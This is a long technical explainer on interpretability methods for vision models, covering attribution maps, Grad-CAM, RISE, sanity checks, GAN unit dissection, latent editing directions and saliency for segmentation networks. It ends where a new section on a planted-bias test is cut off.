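# Explaining vision models beyond image classifiers, covering detection, segmentation, image generation and vision-language models

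## Explaining an image classifier, and what other vision models output

Explanation methods for vision models show which parts of an image, or of a neural network's internal activity, led to a given output. Engineers use them to diagnose mistakes and to check whether a model relies on an object itself or on something that tends to appear beside it. Researchers designed most of the early methods, from roughly 2013 to 2018, for image classifiers, which give a whole photograph one score per class. Many other vision models draw boxes around objects, trace outlines, generate pictures, measure how well a caption fits a photograph, or write answers to questions about a photograph. For each of these outputs, it is less obvious what an explanation should explain.

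### From an image to a single number

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the usual classifier as two parts in a row. A backbone turns the image into features, and a classifier head turns the features into a label. Around 2018 the backbone was normally a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image and then over the results, layer after layer. Each filter yields a feature map, or channel: a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in early layers respond to edges, those in deeper layers to more complicated patterns. The head combines the last feature maps into one score per class, which makes 1,000 scores for a network trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A final step, the softmax, turns the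 scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map) is an image-sized map that scores how much each input region affected the output. Computing one requires choosing a target, which is the single number, computed from the model's output, that the map explains. The target has to be a single number because attribution works by measuring how it changes, either by taking its derivative with respect to a pixel or by hiding the pixel and seeing whether the target falls. If the target were the whole list of 1,000 scores, some would rise while others fell, and no single map could describe the result.

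The natural target for explaining a classifier is the score of one class, usually the one the network ranked highest. This can be either the raw score or the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score to generate synthetic images that represent a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. Their attribution maps also start from the raw score.

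### Gradients, Grad-CAM and random masks

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a model in which the class score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

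$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives during training, computes all of them in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and the map keeps the largest in absolute size. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. Because the map only measures the effect of small changes, a bright region does not necessarily mean that the score would collapse if the whole region were removed.

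Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that fine-grained gradient maps look nearly identical for different classes, even in a photograph that holds both a cat and a dog. Their own method works on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like object parts and still keep track of position. It takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every entry of every feature map $A^k$, and averages these derivatives over the $Z$ positions in the map. That gives one weight per channel:

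$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then it adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Activity in a channel with a large positive weight raises the score, and the map is bright wherever such channels are active. Negative regions probably belong to other classes, so the ReLU removes them. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks of the time, so one has to enlarge it to the size of the image. The averaging also gives every position in a channel the same weight. This matters little when the target describes the whole image, but it may matter more when the target describes one object in a corner.

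Grad-CAM needs a differentiable target, but the target doesn't have to be a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to image captioning and to a network that answers questions about pictures. They asked the network what colour a fire hydrant was and, using the same image, made a map for each of three answers. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. They also trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It did so because 78% of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

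Gradient maps and Grad-CAM require access to the inside of the network. Masking does not. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the idea into a sampling procedure. It draws a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens about half of the picture. The classifier then scores the darkened image. After $N$ such masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the estimated importance of pixel $p$ is

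$$S(p) = \frac{s_1 M_1(p) + \dots + s_N M_N(p)}{qN}$$

where $s_i$ is the target score of the image under mask $M_i$, $M_i(p)$ runs from 0 (pixel blacked out) to 1 (pixel untouched), and $q$, the average value of a mask at a pixel, corrects for how often pixels stay visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a plainer reading of the formula: if one ignores the soft edges of the masks, the value at a pixel is the mean score over all the runs in which that pixel remained visible.

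One example in *RISE* is a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, also predicted a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Producing such a map takes a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and they acknowledge that the maps are still sometimes noisy. However, the method works on any model that produces a score, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, treats as its main advantage.

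### Telling a good map from a bad one

A map can look plausible and still be wrong about the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and there is no ground truth to check it against. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which covers patches of the image one at a time and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion. The figure was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak for two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing.

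Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, a test based on human annotation. The tester picks a class that is present in the image, computes the map for it and finds the map's highest point. If that point is on or within 15 pixels of an annotated object of that class, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over classes.

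Photographers tend to put objects near the middle of the image, so the scores should be compared with a baseline that always points at the centre. On the test images of PASCAL VOC07, a benchmark of everyday photographs, this baseline scores 69.5%, while the input gradient on VGG16 scores 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the objects of the class fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. There the baseline drops to 42.6% and the gradient to 56.8%, which widens the margin from 6.5 to 14.2 points. The pointing game also doesn't test maps for classes that are absent from the image. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to fix this by also counting a hit when the network predicts an absent class and the map for that class stays below a threshold.

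A deeper problem with the pointing game is that it rewards maps for matching human annotations. Zhang and colleagues give a map that highlighted a faucet instead of a sink as a typical failure, and explain that faucets often appear together with sinks. But if the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map is correct even though it misses the annotated sink. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same argument about a car on a road. The network may answer "car" partly because of the road, but a test based on a box around the car penalises any map that highlights the road.

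The deletion and insertion tests are an alternative that evaluates an attribution map without human judgment. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, from most to least important according to the map, and reruns the classifier after each step. If the target score falls steeply, the area under its curve is small, which suggests the map is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

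How pixels are removed matters a good deal. If the insertion test restores an oval patch of the picture onto a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image. They found blurring useless for deletion, because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they set the deleted pixels to a constant value instead. The network then receives images unlike those it was trained on, and part of any drop in the score may come from that difference rather than from the missing evidence. The deletion test also probably favors RISE, which builds its maps by darkening regions, much as the test does to grade them.

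*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a much less demanding test that some popular methods still fail. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The weight-randomization test replaces the weights one block at a time, from the top layer down, and compares each new map with the original. Input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get a sharper picture, failed for the same reason. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any training. In a second test, which used networks retrained on shuffled labels, the gradient and Grad-CAM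 maps also changed substantially.

Some results were less clear. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird, so anyone judging by eye would have missed that the signed values no longer correlated with the original ones. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. On a structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps for one large network stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

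Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends partly on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on an empty background, the correct map highlights the digit. A map for an untrained network may well highlight the digit too, since there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps can agree even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each has one centred object.

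So they built tasks in which a trained and a random network ought to give different maps:

- One classifier had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- For images that combined a digit with a geometric shape, one network learned to identify the digit and another the shape.
- For pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, only one of the two determined the label.

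On these tasks plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, and with two objects in view both highlighted the one that mattered.

Yona and Greenfeld's reply does not fully restore confidence in Guided Backpropagation. Its evidence is largely example maps on simple tasks, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the method partly reconstructs its own input. The reply is a stronger argument against using the test to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but think this requirement may be too weak to separate one method from another. That seems right, because any picture computed arbitrarily from the weights would pass. A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass.

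### Looking inside the network

Even a faithful map shows only which regions mattered, not what the network did with them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend attribution for debugging and first audits but consider it insufficient for explaining internal computation.

Work on a model's internals often starts from units, which are single neurons or channels. A unit may respond to one recognisable property or to several that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore use the broader term "feature" for any unit or direction in the model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable property. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many units. A feature may be active whenever a dog is in view without the network using it to recognise dogs, so researchers have to change the feature's activity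 and check whether the output changes.

Ablation sets a unit, feature or component to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, and measures what changes. If the dog score stays put, either the network does not use the feature or it has another route to the same answer. Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. One could run a classifier on a photograph of a dog and again on the same photograph with the dog painted out, then copy one layer's activity from the painted-out run into the intact one. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components $C$ for an input $x$ as

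$$s_C(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[C \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the activity copied in and $M$ is a single number computed from the output. Patching needs a target just as attribution does.

Steering raises or lowers a feature's activity to change the output. It replaces a layer's activity $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength. A common way to find $v$ is to take the layer's average activity on examples with the relevant property and subtract its average on examples without it. Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may also work through side effects, and that a direction found on one kind of data can fail on another.

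All this presupposes that one knows which directions to test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that proposes candidates, by rewriting a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activity $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is typically the ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the activity from that list, $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$. Training minimises

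$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count does not change smoothly, so it gives training no useful gradient. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers name the feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most. Training usually holds the columns at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns to match.

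The features an autoencoder finds are not a definitive list of the model's components. Barez and colleagues, who draw mostly on language models, report that 10 to 50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder never or almost never activate. They also report that often fewer than half the features reappear when training is repeated from a different random start. They advise testing each feature by ablation or steering before claiming that the model uses it.

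Many newer vision models are transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A step called attention then moves information between patches. For each patch, the network computes a weight for every patch in the image; the weights sum to one and set how much of each patch's information goes into the updated vector. These weights look like a ready-made attribution map when laid out over the image, but researchers have long disputed whether they suffice as an explanation. A large weight shows where information came from, but not whether the output depended on it.

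### Five outputs and the choice of target

In principle, these methods apply to any vision model. Each needs a number to explain, which must be differentiable for gradient methods but not for RISE. The difficulty is choosing that number. When Petsiuk and colleagues tried RISE on a captioning model, they used the probability of the next word given the image and the preceding words, so a ten-word caption has ten targets and ten maps. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) lists large pretrained models by their inputs and outputs, and the examples below come from that list.

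| Output | Example | What should the target be? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around objects | Grounding DINO | The class score of one box, its position, or both? Which box counts as the same one after masking has changed the image? |
| Masks that outline objects pixel by pixel | Segment Anything | The score of one pixel, of one object, or a sum over some chosen region? |
| Generated images | Stable Diffusion | Which property of the picture should the number measure, when there is no class score? |
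| Image-text similarity | CLIP | The similarity itself, or its lead over the similarity to other texts? |
| Written text | LLaVA | The probability of one word, of the whole answer, or of a single claim within it? |

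## Image generators, 2018 to 2021, and the effects of switching units off

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. After training, people usually keep only the generator. Progressive GAN, the model in most of the experiments below, passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers, which enlarge a 4 by 4 grid of features into a 256 by 256 pixel image. Each trained copy makes one kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms, and each new list of random numbers produces a different image of that kind.

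Attribution maps do not fit these image generators, which have no input picture whose regions could be hidden and no class score to explain. But generators are convenient for experiments on their internals, because anyone who changes a unit can see the effect in the generated picture.

### Naming a unit, then testing it

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran generated images through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object class. Their target was the area labelled as a given class, such as tree. The network could label 336 object classes, along with some materials and parts of objects.

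The method begins by giving units names:

1. Generate many images and record one unit's activity map for each. In the layer that the team studied most, this is a grid of 8 by 8 numbers.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep only the region where activity exceeds a threshold $t$.
3. Compare that region with the region that the segmentation network assigns to a class $c$.
4. Repeat for all classes and label the unit with the class that matches best.

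The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged activity map of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels of class $c$ in the generated image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over random input vectors. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Usually, more than one unit matched an object. For example, in one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

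Units that match objects were most common in the middle layers of the generator. The first convolutional layer had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissected a scene classifier in the same way and found most object units in the last convolutional layers. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal in a small face generator, whose first layer contributed high-level facial features and whose later layers contributed edges and textures.

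As in a classifier, a match alone does not show that the unit has any effect on the output. So the team set a group of units $U$ to zero to get an ablated image $x_a$, then forced the same units to a high value to get an image $x_i$, and compared the area of the object in the two:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

$P$ is the set of positions where Bau and colleagues intervened. The high value is the units' average activity at places where the object is present. Trying every group of 20 units out of 512 would take far too long, so they gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1, adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to make $\delta$ large, and kept the 20 strongest units.

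### What disappears, what stays and where a door can go

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other groups of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when that type of room nearly always contains it, as conference rooms do chairs. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Alternatively, more than 20 units may contribute to chairs, so the remaining units can still draw them.

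Some evidence of such backups comes from a kitchen generator in which Bau and colleagues could predict, with 78.2% accuracy, whether the picture would contain a large window from the activity of one window unit. Large windows often appeared while the unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw them too. Ablating a unit on its own can therefore miss its role. Dixit and colleagues instead removed many combinations of units and averaged each unit's contribution over them, which gives its Shapley value. They calculated this for all 1,987 filters of their face generator, with a separate value for each pixel.

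The 2020 paper also reports that ablating the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images of churches. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree then hid. That may be right, but the layers after the ablated one run again on the altered activity, and they could just as well have filled the gap from its surroundings.

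Forcing units on gave the clearest evidence that a unit's effect depends on context. In *GAN Dissection*, the team activated the same 20 door units at different places in images of churches. A door appeared when the place was on a building, and its size, orientation and material suited the wall. The intervention worked best where a door was plausible, such as where there was already a window. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The team traced the change through the network and found that it grew in later layers for positions on a building but stayed smaller near trees and sky. The later layers evidently suppress a door in the wrong place, though the team could not explain how.

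One use of ablation was to remove visible defects from generated images. A person looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units that went with defects. Ablating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. However, the team computed the distance on 10,000 images chosen because the defective units were highly active in them, so the average image from this generator would improve by less.

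### What a generator leaves out

Dissection can only find objects that a generator draws. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects that it leaves out. They segmented 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and compared the average area of each object class. A Progressive GAN for churches produced too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN, a later design, came much closer to real bedrooms but still lacked doors, wardrobes and people.

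To summarise such differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ give the mean pixel count for each class in generated and training images, and the matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ give how the counts vary together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older model, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN's gap is larger than sampling noise.

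A low count of people could mean that the generator leaves them out, or that it draws them so badly that the segmentation network fails to detect them. To distinguish the two, the team took photographs that contained people and searched for the closest picture the generator could make to each one. Searching over random input vectors failed because the network has too many layers, so they searched instead for internal activity that would make the later layers reproduce the photograph. The later layers can make every picture that the whole generator can, so if they cannot make a picture, the whole generator cannot either.

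Large human figures were missing from the reconstructions, and the scene continued where they had stood. The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that the missing people are not a failure of the search. This is not quite proof, because the search stayed close to an initial guess and photographs are harder to match than generated images. Scarcity in the training photographs alone does not explain the omissions, since the church generator omitted people more than fountains, even though people are more common in those photographs. The team left this result unexplained.

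### Directions that change one attribute

Units in the middle of a generator are useful for editing objects with a location in the scene. To edit properties of the whole picture, such as a person's age, researchers changed the input vector. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the input vectors of the two groups. To steer the attribute, they moved an input vector along $n$, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

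The boundaries for Progressive GAN correctly sorted over 95% of held-out faces from the two extremes and over 75% of the remaining 480,000, many of which are ambiguous. The person stayed recognisable after small edits, but large edits changed the face into a different person's.

Many directions also changed things they were not meant to change, a problem known as entanglement. Making a face older tended to make it more male. In the training photographs age, gender and eyeglasses go together, and the generated faces reproduced these correlations closely. Shen and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting from one direction the part that it shares with another:

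$$n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\,n_2$$

Moving along the new direction changes the first attribute and should leave the second unchanged. Adding eyeglasses raised the age score a lot, but raising the age barely affected the eyeglasses score. Some of this asymmetry may come from the classifier, which was trained on photographs of celebrities and could associate glasses with age.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found ways to control StyleGAN's images without a classifier. StyleGAN converts the random vector into a second vector, $w$, and feeds $w$ to every layer. The team sampled many values of $w$, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which $w$ varies most, and named each direction by hand after seeing how it changed the image. Only the first 20 directions changed viewpoint and layout. One of them changed both head rotation and gender, but when the team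 applied it to only the first three layers, it changed mostly rotation.

Other combinations were harder to separate. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The direction for wrinkles aged adults but barely changed a child's face. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used named controls for diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, instead of GANSpace directions because many of those directions still change several attributes at once.

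Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, returned to single channels. StyleGAN2 converts $w$ into one style value per channel, which scales that channel up or down. Changing a style value can therefore adjust a channel by degrees, whereas ablation only switches it off. They measured how far each number controls a single attribute, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The random input scored 0.31, $w$ scored 0.54 and the style values scored 0.75. In a face generator, 1,871 of 6,048 channels acted consistently on one region, and separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

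To find the channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues compared the average style values of 10 to 30 example faces with the average over all faces. InterFaceGAN needed about 20,000 examples. Their edits of gender, grey hair and lipstick also changed other attributes less than those of InterFaceGAN or GANSpace. *Generative Fields* (2025) also found that edits of pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on a few channels. But of the 26 attributes Wu and colleagues tried, only 16 had their own channel. The other ten included "young" and "chubby", perhaps more because such words cover several features than because the network failed. Looking young, for example, involves skin, hair and face shape.

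### Which units can have a name

Dissection can only label a unit with one of the segmentation network's classes. To see how much this matters, Bau and colleagues showed people the images that most activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator and asked them to label each unit in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. The segmentation network confidently labelled 154 of these, 104 of them with the same word people used, and most of the other labels were near misses such as "ottoman" for "sofa". It gave no confident label to the remaining 47, including a unit that responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the network had no class.

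The segmentation network's vocabulary limits the method, but people did not agree on names for 311 units either, and a longer list of classes might not help with those. The network also makes mistakes within its vocabulary. In tests on real scenes, its average IoU for objects was only 23.4%. It detected sky and buildings in the distorted bedrooms generated by WGAN-GP, and the team had to discard the units associated with unrealistic images.

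A label can also be correct but too general. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested this on a classifier of bird species. With a fixed vocabulary of everyday objects, the method labelled units "bird" and "animal", among other things. With a segmentation network that accepts any list of words, it could name colours, species and body parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, 100 participants rated the relevance of the fixed labels at 2.59 and the open ones at 4.30. But they rated the fixed labels higher for matching the highlighted regions, at 3.83 to 3.32. "Bird" is hard to fault on a picture of a bird, so people may not notice when a vocabulary is too coarse.

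Even the open method depends on someone putting the right word in its list. One unit in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no entry for them, so the method labeled the unit "trade name" until La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words.

The vocabulary also limits the causal measurements. If ablating the tree units also altered the light, counting labelled pixels would not reveal the change. The repair of defective images avoided this problem because people chose the units and judged the results by eye.

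Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used learned features instead of a list of words to look for omissions in four diffusion models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on the activity of DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, and compared how strongly each feature responded to 10,000 photographs and to images generated from the same captions. The models underproduced bird feeders, DVD discs and blank white space on documents, among other things that a list of object classes would be unlikely to include. The comparison still misses features that DINOv2 represents poorly. Features that were rare in the photographs tended to show the largest discrepancies, so rarity seemed to matter here, unlike with the people missing from the churches.

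## Explaining a chosen region of a segmentation, from 2019

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a list of class scores and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. A street scene of 512 by 1024 pixels has more than half a million of these lists. The resulting mask shows where the network found a car or a tumour, but not what evidence it used, and some of that evidence may lie outside the object.

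To explain a segmentation, one first chooses a request region, the part that the explanation should account for. It can be one pixel, one object or every pixel in the image. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond* that one could explain each pixel separately with a method made for classifiers, but a single object would then need thousands of maps. The usual remedy is to add up the scores in the region.

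### One score for a whole region

Seg-Grad-CAM extends Grad-CAM in this way. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, replaced the single class score with the sum

$$y^c_{\mathcal M} = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M} y^c_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the request region and $y^c_{ij}$ is the raw score for class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

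Vinogradova and colleagues tried the method on a U-Net, a network whose encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of features, called the bottleneck, and whose decoder enlarges the grid to full size. When the region was the whole image and the class was sky, the map was brightest on a tree. They suggest that trees may help the network predict sky, but they did not test this by removing the tree. Gipiškis and colleagues cite this as an example of a network detecting the sky primarily because of nearby trees, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

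The choice of layer also affects the map. Grad-CAM normally uses a classifier's last convolutional layer, but in the U-Net the bottleneck gave more informative maps. Maps from layers closer to the output looked more like the segmentation mask.

### How a sum can hide an input

Adding up scores can make evidence disappear. Suppose that a region has two pixels, whose scores depend on two inputs $a$ and $b$:

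$$y_1 = 2a + b, \qquad y_2 = -2a + 3b$$

The two pixels' scores have gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 3)$ with respect to $(a, b)$, so both depend on $a$. But the scores sum to $4b$, with gradient $(0, 4)$, so a map for the whole region would give $a$ no importance. In a street scene, a kerb might act like $a$ if it raised the road score on one side and lowered it on the other.

Hiding the input instead of taking a derivative has the same problem. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the scores are 3 and 1. Setting $a$ to zero changes them to 1 and 3, but their sum is still 4.

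One solution is to compute a separate gradient for each pixel and add up the absolute values, which gives $(4, 4)$, but this takes a backward pass per pixel. Another is to hide $a$ and count only the drops in the pixels' scores. The first pixel's score drops by 2 and the second's does not drop, so the total is 2 and $a$ counts as important.

### Maps that keep track of position

Seg-Grad-CAM has a separate problem with small regions because it keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per channel. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that the map can therefore extend beyond the chosen pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the prediction for that pixel. Some highlighted areas may have had no influence on the prediction.

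Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, multiplied gradients and feature maps position by position instead:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c_{\mathcal M}}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big] \odot A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is a feature map, Pool takes the mean or maximum of the gradients within each window, Up restores the result to its original size, and $\odot$ multiplies values at matching positions. With mean pooling, a window that covers the whole feature map reproduces Seg-Grad-CAM, while a window of one cell keeps every gradient separate. The finest maps often highlighted too little for the network to repeat its prediction from the highlighted area alone.

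*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) introduced Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, which omits the pooling. In a street scene, its map for cars covered only the cars, whereas the Seg-Grad-CAM map also covered sky, trees and parts of the street. The methods differed more on a wisdom tooth in a dental X-ray and a tumour in a kidney scan, where only Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM marked the area around the target.

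These comparisons rest on a few example images. Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM does not produce a finer grid than the layer it uses, despite its name, and Rheude and colleagues warn that it fails when the bottleneck is too small. It still takes the gradient of a summed score, so inputs can cancel out as in the toy example.

### The smallest context that restores a prediction

*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) uses another method, grid saliency, mainly to explain the role of context, the part of the image outside the object. The method keeps the object, replaces everything else with a flat colour, and searches for the smallest piece of context that restores the network's original score inside the object.

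Let $x$ be the image and $x_R$ a copy in which only the object in region $R$ remains. A map $M$, with values from 0 to 1, sets how much of the original to restore at each position:

$$x_M = M \circ x + (1 - M) \circ x_R$$

The method then searches for the $M$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|M\|_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R} \max\big(f_c(x)_{ij} - f_c(x_M)_{ij},\, 0\big)$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. The first term adds up the restored context, so it keeps the map small. The second term is the average shortfall: how far the scores in the region are below their original values. A pixel whose score rises counts as zero and cannot make up for a loss elsewhere, which avoids the cancellation in the toy example.

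If the object alone gets its original score, both terms are zero when $M$ is zero everywhere, so the best map is empty. Some large cars and pedestrians had empty maps, and Hoyer and colleagues conclude that the network did not need context to segment them. The network may still use context for these objects, since the object and its surroundings may provide the same information. The map can also be empty when removing the context causes a small drop in score, because restoring context lowers the total only if it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first.

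The maps are coarse, with 4 by 4 cells for the small test images and 16 by 32 for street scenes. A finer map could restore the score through meaningless patterns that happen to affect the network. However, a cell that covers a small object also covers much of its surroundings, so the team left small objects out of its statistics.

### A test with a planted bias

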